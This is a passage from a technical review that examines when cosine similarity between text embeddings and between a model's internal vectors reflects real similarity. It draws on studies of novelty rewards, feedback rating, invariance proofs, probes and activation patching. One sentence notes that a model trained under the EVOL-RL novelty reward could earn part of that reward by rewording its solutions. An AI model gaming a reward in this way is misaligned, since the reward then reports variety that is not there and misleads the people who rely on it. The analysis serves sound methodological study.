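Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025; a different Zhou from the one who studied word frequency) use the cosine to train a model in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*. In their method, EVOL-RL, the model writes 64 solutions to a mathematics problem, and the most common final answer counts as correct. Among the solutions with that answer, the method gives a higher reward to those whose reasoning has a lower cosine with the others. This encourages variety only if a low cosine indicates a different approach and not just different wording.

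Zhou and colleagues used 60 competition problems to test whether cosine similarity distinguishes solutions that take different mathematical approaches. For each problem, they sampled solution pairs from the third with the highest cosines and the third with the lowest. DeepSeek-V3.2 then judged whether the two solutions in each pair used the same approach. Its verdicts matched the cosine in 83.9% of cases. It judged 90.6% of the low-cosine pairs to be different and 77.2% of the high-cosine pairs to be the same. It judged the other 22.8% of high-cosine pairs to be different, although the paper states that the embedding rarely marks two distinct solutions as similar.

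Agreement rose from 75.0% on problems with solutions under 3,000 tokens to 92.2% on problems with solutions over 6,000 tokens. So length didn't make the scores useless here, even though many encoders give longer texts higher cosines. Each comparison used only cosines from the same problem, which removes some of the variation in length.

To separate wording from reasoning, Zhou and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 reword 300 solutions while keeping every step. The average cosine was 0.834 between reworded solutions and their originals, and 0.681 between different solutions to the same problem. Rewording therefore produced a cosine distance of 0.166, about half the 0.319 between different solutions, although Zhou and colleagues conclude that it changes a solution's embedding only marginally. Some of the "different" solutions probably used the same approach, which would make their average distance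 smaller than that between distinct approaches. Even so, a model could earn part of the reward for novelty by changing its phrasing.

The method seems to have produced more than new phrasing. With the novelty reward, the model solved 43.2% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 27.0% without it. The figure was 39.7% when OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small replaced the original Qwen encoder. In a separate analysis, a language model compared pairs of correct solutions without using embeddings. It judged that 11.1% of the pairs (25) used different approaches before training and 22.2% (51) did afterwards. These counts are small, and Zhou and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

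### Comments on the same paragraph

Comparisons within one subject are harder, and whether the cosine is useful can depend on the encoder and the input. In *SEFORA*, Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models give students the same feedback on their essays as instructors do. They split the feedback into single points, and two graduate students rated 120 pairs of points from 0 (unrelated or contradictory) to 4 (nearly equivalent).

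This scale takes stance into account. "This paragraph is great!" and "This paragraph is a little choppy" get a 0, although both are general remarks about the quality of the same paragraph. "Too many repeated words" and "Try to broaden the vocabulary used" get a 4, although they have almost no words in common. Measures of shared wording therefore correlated poorly with the human ratings, with Pearson correlations below 0.1. The correlations for the embedding models MiniLM and MPNet were below 0.3.

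The cosine from text-embedding-3-large had a correlation of 0.67, the highest of the embedding methods. The researchers reached this figure only by putting "Semantic content of instructor feedback on a student-written paragraph" in front of each comment, and they report that the result depended heavily on such context. If they chose the prefix because it worked best on these 120 pairs, the correlation would probably be somewhat lower on new pairs.

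Language models with the full rating guideline did better, but not all of them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached 0.81 and GPT-5.1 reached 0.80, while GPT-5 nano, at 0.60, was worse than the best cosine. The two students' ratings correlated with each other at r = 0.76. This is not a ceiling for the models, because the researchers compared them with the average of the two students, which contains less noise than either student's ratings. A third student who agreed equally well with each of the first two would correlate with their average at

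r√(2/(1 + r)) = 0.76 × √(2/1.76) = 0.81.

The best language models were thus about as good as another human rater, while the cosine was worse. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues don't report results for contradictory pairs separately, so we don't know how much of the cosine's shortfall comes from missing opposite stances.

### What an answer says and how it says it

For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu and colleagues selected 90 pairs of answers to open-ended prompts from across the range of cosines. They also edited some answers to vary the form while keeping the content. Three people rated the overall similarity of each pair from 1 to 5. In a second round, three people separately rated how similar the answers were in content and in form.

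Form mattered to people's overall impression, though less than meaning did. Overall ratings correlated with ratings of meaning at 0.714 after controlling for form, and with ratings of form at 0.326 after controlling for meaning. Cosine similarity, computed with the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B, correlated with ratings of meaning at 0.417. Its correlation with ratings of form, 0.140, was not statistically significant.

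The cosine may still be sensitive to some aspects of style, despite its low correlation with form. People noticed layout most, especially whether both answers used lists. In a larger set of 500 pairs, the cosine had little correlation with shared use of lists (0.139) or headings (−0.020), but it correlated at 0.63 to 0.65 with two measures of shared wording and at 0.53 to 0.54 with similarity in grammar. Answers with the same content often share words and sentence patterns, so these correlations can't show whether wording affects the cosine directly, but the rewording experiment with mathematics solutions suggests that it does.

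The cosine was also only weakly related to whether two answers were equally long (0.075). This is consistent with the earlier evidence on text length, which concerns what happens when both texts get longer.

The same encoder's correlation with ratings of meaning rose to 0.606 when Qiu and colleagues applied it to single sentences and matched each sentence of one answer with the closest sentence of the other. Even BLEU and ROUGE-L, which measure shared wording, reached 0.538 and 0.525. With only 90 pairs, these estimates are imprecise, and a 95% confidence interval for the whole-answer cosine would run from roughly 0.23 to 0.57. But the step-level comparison of reasoning across languages also favored matching smaller units, and the whole-answer cosine did even worse there.

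The whole-answer score can be high even when two answers differ in meaning and form. In one pair with a cosine of 0.852, the answers defined their subject differently and differed in length and structure. People rated their similarity 3 out of 5 for meaning, 1 for form and 2 overall. A study that counted every pair above 0.8 as a repetition would have included this pair.

### Designing a check

A validation has to sample pairs from the whole range of scores, because the pairs between the very high and very low scores are the hardest to classify. If the cosine had done no better than a coin flip on the middle third of pairs in the EVOL-RL test, agreement over all pairs would have been (77.2 + 50 + 90.6)/3, or about 73%, instead of 83.9%.

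The range should also be the one to which the claim applies. If the standard deviation of the scores in a study is only u times that in the validation sample, a correlation r shrinks to about

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²),

provided that the relationship is linear and the scatter around it stays the same. With r = 0.86 and u = 0.5, the result is 0.64. With u = 0.3, it is 0.45. Narrower range may therefore explain part of the gap between the strong correlations for conversations and the 0.417 for answers to the same prompt.

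Raters should not know the score, or anything else that suggests the expected answer. In the medical study, Nananukul and Kejriwal had an outside expert, a licensed veterinarian, review 50 of the judge's verdicts, and the expert agreed with 49. But the expert saw each verdict and the judge's reason for it, and may have accepted some they would not have reached alone. The agreement would be more convincing if the expert had marked the answers before seeing the verdicts. When the judges are language models, presenting some pairs in both orders also helps. Kong and colleagues did this for 20 pairs, and the judges' ratings were highly consistent.

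The question raters answer has to match the claim being tested. If the claim is that models share ideas, raters should say whether two answers have the same main idea, because a rating of general similarity also reflects topic and tone. If the claim is about stance, they should record which side each answer takes. If it is about truth, they need the source to check the answers against, because two answers can match perfectly and both be false.

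Agreement with a model judge is weaker evidence than agreement with people because the judge may make the same mistakes as the encoder. Both are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, and both may treat shared wording as shared meaning. As an invented example, suppose that the cosine and the judge's rating each consist of true similarity in meaning, similarity in wording, and independent noise, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.5. Suppose also that people's ratings consist of meaning and noise only, again with variances of 1 and 0.5. The cosine then correlates with the judge at

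2/2.5 = 0.80,

but with people only at

1/√(2.5 × 1.5) = 0.52.

A second model judge with the same weakness would agree with both the first judge and the cosine, so agreement between judges does not rule out that weakness. In the study of conversations, the two judges' ratings of meaning correlated at 0.782. GPT-5.6 Sol, which comes from the same company as the encoder, gave ratings closer to the cosine than the other judge did. That may be a coincidence, but only human ratings could rule out a shared bias. Zhou and colleagues avoided this particular risk by using a judge and an encoder from different developers. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite evidence that model judges are sensitive to the length, position and presentation of answers and can favour text by similar models.

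The medical study did the reverse, taking the judge's agreement with embeddings as support for the judge. Neither study showed that its measure agrees with people, because each validated one automated measure against the other. The medical researchers had better evidence from tests where the right verdict was known in advance. Their judge accepted 119 of 120 paraphrased questions and rejected all 156 deliberate mismatches. Such tests can catch gross failures, but clear-cut cases are easier than the ones a judge usually has to decide.

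Human ratings have errors too, but researchers can measure them by having several people rate the same pairs. Human ratings are also expensive, so the study of essay feedback used them only to choose a judge, which then made the remaining comparisons. The 120 rated pairs were enough to show that one language model was about as reliable as another human rater and that a smaller model was less reliable than cosine similarity.

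## Cosines between a model's own internal vectors

People can check an encoder's scores by reading the texts, but nobody can look at two internal vectors of a language model and say how similar they should be. Researchers who compare these vectors usually assume that a high cosine means the model treats two things alike, such as the words "dog" and "cat" or the same question in English and Spanish. This assumption can fail because two models can behave identically even when the cosine for the same pair is very different in each model.

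### Same predictions, different cosines

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) demonstrates the problem for recommender systems. Its models assign a vector to every user and every item, such as a film, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. In an invented example, two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0, and two users have the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1). The first user's predicted interest is 3 + 1 = 4 in the first film and 3 − 1 = 2 in the second. The second user's predictions are the reverse.

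Multiplying the first coordinate of both films by ten and dividing the first coordinate of both users by ten changes none of the predictions. The first user's score for the first film, for example, is still 10 × 0.3 + 1 × 1 = 4. But the cosine between the films is now (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.98. Rescaling the second coordinate instead makes it −0.98. The two versions of the model make the same recommendations, even though the films seem nearly identical by cosine in one and nearly opposite in the other.

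In Steck and colleagues' notation, X is a table of which users consumed which items, the rows of XA are the user vectors, and the rows of B are the item vectors. The predictions are XABᵀ. For any diagonal matrix D without zeros on its diagonal,

(XAD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = XADD⁻¹Bᵀ = XABᵀ.

The dot products between items become BD⁻²Bᵀ, where D does not cancel.

Whether training permits this rescaling depends on the regularisation, a penalty on large values that keeps a model from fitting noise in the data. Steck and colleagues compare two common forms. One penalises the product of the matrices:

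‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Rescaling leaves ABᵀ as it was, so every rescaled version is an equally good solution. The other form penalises the user vectors and the item vectors separately:

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²).

Rescaling changes this penalty, as the table's last column shows for the films and users above, but all four versions make the same predictions.

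| Films | Users | Cosine between the films | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1) | (3, 1), (3, −1) | 0 | 24 |
| (10, 1), (10, −1) | (0.3, 1), (0.3, −1) | 0.98 | 204 |
| (1, 10), (1, −10) | (3, 0.1), (3, −0.1) | −0.98 | 220 |
| (1.73, 1), (1.73, −1) | (1.73, 1), (1.73, −1) | 0.50 | 16 |

No version with these predictions has a sum below 16, so separate penalties lead to the last row and a cosine of 0.50. The only change still possible is to rotate all the vectors together, which does not affect cosines. The cosine is therefore unique, but that does not necessarily make it a good measure of similarity, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether it is.

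In these linear models, the product penalty is equivalent to dropout, the common technique of randomly blanking out parts of the input during training. Steck and colleagues show that when the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, the cosines differed greatly between three rescalings, none of them extreme. They expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where each layer may have its own regularisation, but they did not test any.

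### The output vectors of a language model

Language models also make their predictions with dot products. The model turns the text so far into a context vector h, and it has an output vector g for each token in its vocabulary. The probability that token y comes next is

P(y) = exp(h · g_y) / Σ_z exp(h · g_z),

a formula known as the softmax. Nielsen and Grivas (2026), in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, a paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, prove that the cosine between two output vectors does not constrain these probabilities. For any two different output vectors, another model exists that gives the same probabilities for every input but has a cosine of 1 between them, and yet another has a cosine of −1.

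The proof adds the same vector v to every output vector. This multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp(h · v), which cancels, so the fraction doesn't change. An earlier working paper, *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (Nielsen, 2026), gives an example with the output vectors (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), whose cosine is 0.8. Adding (−0.75, −0.75), the negative of their midpoint, turns them into (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), with a cosine of −1. Adding (−1.25, −0.25) instead turns them into (−0.25, 0.25) and (−0.75, 0.75), with a cosine of 1.

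Centering the output vectors removes the freedom to shift them, but the cosine can still mislead. Nielsen's example has five labels with the vectors (1.4, −1), (1.4, 1), (−0.9, 0.3), (−1, 0) and (−0.9, −0.3), which sum to zero. The labels at (−0.9, 0.3) and (−0.9, −0.3) have a cosine of 0.8, but they can never tie for the highest score, because another label always scores higher when their scores are equal. The labels at (1.4, 1) and (−0.9, 0.3) can tie for the highest score, despite a cosine of about −0.6. This example shows less than the main theorem does, because for the context vector (−1, 0) the two similar labels both score 0.9, close to the top score of 1, so their high cosine does correspond to similar probabilities there.

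Other comparisons of output vectors are more informative. Some classifiers decide separately whether each label applies, and count a label as present if the dot product of its vector with the input vector is positive. Two labels whose vectors have a cosine of −1 can therefore never both be present. Nielsen and Grivas prove that, for these classifiers, the cosines between all pairs of label vectors determine which combinations of labels are possible. For a softmax model, one needs the cosines between all differences of output vectors, such as g_dog − g_cat and g_dog − g_car. These determine which rankings of the tokens are possible, because "dog" ranks above "cat" exactly when h · (g_dog − g_cat) is positive. Adding the same vector to every output vector leaves these differences unchanged.

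The shift argument applies only to output vectors, and Nielsen says that it does not settle whether cosines between context vectors are meaningful. But cosines between context vectors can also change without affecting the model's probabilities. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that for any invertible matrix M, replacing each g by Mg and each h by (M⁻¹)ᵀh leaves every probability unchanged. Rescaling the films and users is a special case. Many current models multiply each coordinate of the context vector by a learned constant just before the output step. Multiplying one of these constants by ten and dividing the matching coordinate of every output vector by ten would therefore change the cosines but not the outputs, provided the model does not also use its output vectors to represent input words.

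These proofs show that a model's behaviour does not determine its cosines. The cosines in an actual model need not be random, though, because training produces one of the many equivalent versions, and similar tokens may well tend to have similar vectors in that version. This has to be tested in each model, since the answer for one need not hold for another that behaves in the same way.

### An inner product tied to the model's behaviour

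Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues suggest in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a measure of similarity should not change when a transformation leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged. The ordinary cosine can change under such a transformation. Park and colleagues propose replacing the dot product with the causal inner product, which stays the same.

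They start with a concept that can vary on its own, such as male/female, which distinguishes "king" from "queen". English/French can vary independently of male/female, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English/French and English/Russian cannot vary independently of each other, because a word cannot be French and Russian at once. A causal inner product gives zero for the directions of any two concepts that can vary independently.

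Finding such an inner product directly would require the directions of a great many concepts. Park and colleagues avoid this with an assumption about words drawn at random from the vocabulary: knowing that a word is French tells one very little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to the formula

⟨u, w⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ w,

where u and w are differences between output vectors, and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the output vectors in the vocabulary. Multiplying a coordinate by ten makes its variance a hundred times as large, and Σ⁻¹ divides by that variance, so the change cancels. The same holds for any invertible M, because Σ becomes MΣMᵀ and

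(Mu)ᵀ(MΣMᵀ)⁻¹(Mw) = uᵀΣ⁻¹w.

In effect, the formula whitens the output vectors before taking an ordinary dot product. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses this form to study how separately models represent different languages.

The formula gives one of many possible causal inner products. Requiring independent concepts to have an inner product of zero leaves d scale factors free in a d-dimensional space. Park and colleagues set them all to one and acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing them. Because of its invariance, the inner product doesn't depend on arbitrary coordinates, but it still depends on these scale factors.

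Park and colleagues also prove that, under their definitions, each concept has a vector that can be added to the context vector to change the probability of that concept without affecting independent ones. Adding the male/female vector makes "queen" more likely relative to "king", but doesn't change the relative probability of "king" and "roi". Their experiments with LLaMA-2 support the framework for a variety of concepts. For example, the differences between matched words such as "king" and "queen" were more parallel to the concept's direction than differences between random words.

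Near-zero cosines between independent concepts are weaker evidence, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the size of the smallest LLaMA-2, rarely have a cosine more than about 0.03 from zero. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* raises this objection to work on categories and hierarchies of concepts in the same framework, and reports that the predicted right angles also appear where they should not. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that evidence for linear concepts in one model does not guarantee that they exist in another with different training data or architecture.

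### Why the proofs don't transfer to sentence encoders

Contrastive training does constrain the angles between an encoder's vectors, because the loss depends on their cosines. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) makes this point in reply to Steck and colleagues, who themselves suggest training on the cosine as one remedy. Bouhsine argues that requiring the item vectors to have length 1 during training rules out every rescaling.

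His proof also requires the item vectors to be numerous and varied enough for the length constraint to fix their cosines, which is likely for any large training set. Suppose there are only two item vectors, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which have length 1 and a cosine of 0. Stretching the first coordinate and shrinking the second can turn them into (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which also have length 1 but a cosine of 0.5. Adjusting the user vectors in the opposite way would preserve all the predictions. A third item at (1, 0) would prevent this, because the same stretch would give it a length of 1.22.

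Normalising the vectors after training does not help. Dividing (10, 1) and (10, −1) by their lengths leaves their cosine at 0.98, because training had already set the coordinates. You notes that OpenAI's and Google's embedding models returned vectors of length 1 in April 2025, while many other providers' models did not. Unit length does not prove that training constrained the angles, however, because that depends on the loss the developers used.

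Bouhsine's reply defends using the cosine to compare texts with a suitable encoder, though length, wording and language still affect the score. This defence doesn't apply to the internal vectors of an ordinary language model, which training adjusts only through their effect on next-token probabilities. Bouhsine accepts Steck and colleagues' warning in some cases, including deep networks with dropout and weight decay, and vectors normalised only after training.

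### Information that the cosine misses

A low cosine between internal vectors doesn't prove that a model doesn't represent a similarity. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave three chat models 30 invented characters to play, in 600 conversations per model with 15 replies each. They recorded the model's internal vector just before each reply and tried to identify the character from it in two ways. The first was to find the ten vectors with the highest cosines to it among conversations with known characters. The second was to use a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns how much weight to give each coordinate.

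The table shows the AUC averaged over characters. Guessing would give 0.5. The last two rows show results for the cosine method repeated with the vectors reduced to ten directions.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Cosine, all directions | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Cosine, ten directions from the probe | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
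| Cosine, ten directions with the most variance | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |

The vectors contain much more information about the character than their cosines show. The directions with the most variance don't distinguish the characters, so other differences between the conversations affect the cosines more. Even after centering, normalising and removing leading directions, the cosines captured less information about the character than the vectors contain.

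The size of the mismatch depends on the task, and a researcher can't know in advance whether it will be large. When Sun and colleagues classified the sentiment of single sentences, the probe's lead over the cosine was only 0.03 to 0.09, and limiting the cosine to the probe's directions lowered the AUC for two of the three models. They describe the mismatch as absent here, though "small" would be more accurate.

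The probe shows that a vector contains information about the character, but the model might not use that information when it writes its reply.

### Predicting transfer between languages

Cosines between internal vectors may be useful for prediction. For example, developers who lack training data in one language often train a model on another and hope that the skill carries over. This might work better if the model's vectors for the two languages are similar. Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) tested this idea for 12 African languages in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*

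Idris and colleagues used three multilingual models trained to fill in gaps in text: AfriBERTa, AfroXLM-R and Serengeti. They averaged each model's final token vectors for each of 1,012 sentences in every language. For each pair of languages, they computed the average cosine between translations and a "cosine gap", which is that average minus the average cosine over all sentence pairs. Then they trained each model on one language and tested it on another, in 816 runs covering three tasks: finding names, labelling parts of speech and classifying sentiment.

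Across the nine combinations of model and task, the plain cosine's rank correlation with the test results averaged 0.34 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. The cosine gap's correlation averaged 0.41. Both measures therefore predict transfer, but only moderately.

Comparing different models gave the opposite result. The following figures are for finding names, where the test score, F1, runs from 0 to 1.

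| Model | Average cosine gap | Average F1 | Correlation across language pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriBERTa | 0.035 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| AfroXLM-R | 0.010 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Serengeti | 0.004 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| All three together | | | −0.18 |

Within each model, a larger gap went with better transfer. But AfriBERTa had by far the largest gaps and the worst results, so the correlation turned negative when Idris and colleagues pooled the models. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. Such a reversal is to be expected if each model has its own geometry. Comparing a gap of 0.035 in one model with a gap of 0.004 in another doesn't show which of them transfers better.

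The cosine gap was a useful first filter for choosing a training language. With AfriBERTa, it picked the best language for finding names in 50% of cases, compared with 9% by chance. With the other two models, it did so in 25% and 33% of cases. For sentiment, where there were only six languages, it was right in 17% to 33% of cases, compared with 20% by chance.

Idris and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not show that similar vectors cause good transfer. Shared vocabulary and grammar may both give related languages similar vectors and improve transfer between them. Distance in the language family tree, which can be measured without a model, predicted transfer almost as well as the cosine gap on the first two tasks (0.44 against 0.50 on average) and better with AfroXLM-R. Training data is another possible common cause, since F1 was 25% to 27% higher for target languages in the model's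 training data. The significance tests also overstate the evidence if they treat the 132 language pairs as independent, because each language occurs in 22 of them.

A measure that avoids one fault of the cosine does not necessarily predict transfer better. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) recommends CKA because text length affects it less. CKA compares the pattern of similarities among sentences in one language with the pattern in the other. The paper advises researchers to presume that a result is an artefact if it holds for the cosine but vanishes under CKA. In the African study, CKA's average correlation with transfer was only 0.10, so researchers following this advice would have dismissed a relationship between the cosine and transfer that has some practical value.

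### Changing the vectors to see what happens

To show that a model treats two internal vectors alike, a researcher has to change a vector while the model is running and observe the output. The most direct way to do this is activation patching, which replaces an internal vector in one run of the model with one from another run. If the model treats the two vectors alike, the swap should make little difference to the output.

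Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 after an English question about the capital of France. A researcher replaces the model's vector at one layer with the vector from the Spanish version of the question, and the probability is still 0.88. The model may not be using that vector, so as a control the researcher swaps in the vector from a question about the capital of Japan. If the probability of "Paris" then falls to 0.05, the model is using the vector, and the English and Spanish versions are nearly interchangeable at that layer.

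Unlike the cosine, this test doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Rescaling the vectors at that layer and adjusting the rest of the network to compensate would also rescale the inserted vector, so the output would be the same. An intervention can also show that a cosine is misleading. In GPT-2, for example, interventions showed that the dominating dimensions, which determined which tokens looked alike, had almost no effect on the model's predictions.

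*Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) applies patching to translation. Suppose a model is translating "horse" into Italian, and a researcher inserts a vector from a prompt that translates "cloud" between two other languages. If the model represents the concept separately from the language, it should answer "nuvola", the Italian for "cloud". Inserting an average of vectors from several language pairs made such answers more likely, but averaging vectors from five prompts in a single language pair did not, so averaging alone does not explain the gain. If each language represented a cloud in its own unrelated way, mixing the vectors should have made the answer less likely.

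Other interventions change only part of a vector. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) looks for the directions that carry a concept. Removing them erased most of the information about whether a verb was singular or plural. For at least one concept in two language models, changing the vector along these directions also controlled the concept's value in the next word. A similar test could show whether the chat models in Sun and colleagues' study use the directions the probe found. If they do, moving a vector along those directions should make the model write like a different character without changing the subject of its reply.

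Interventions can also mislead. A swap may have no effect because the same information reaches the output through the vectors of other tokens. Repeating the swap at several layers and token positions helps with this problem. A large artificial change can produce a vector unlike any that occurs in normal use, and the model's response to that vector may be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary text. Using vectors from real inputs reduces this risk.
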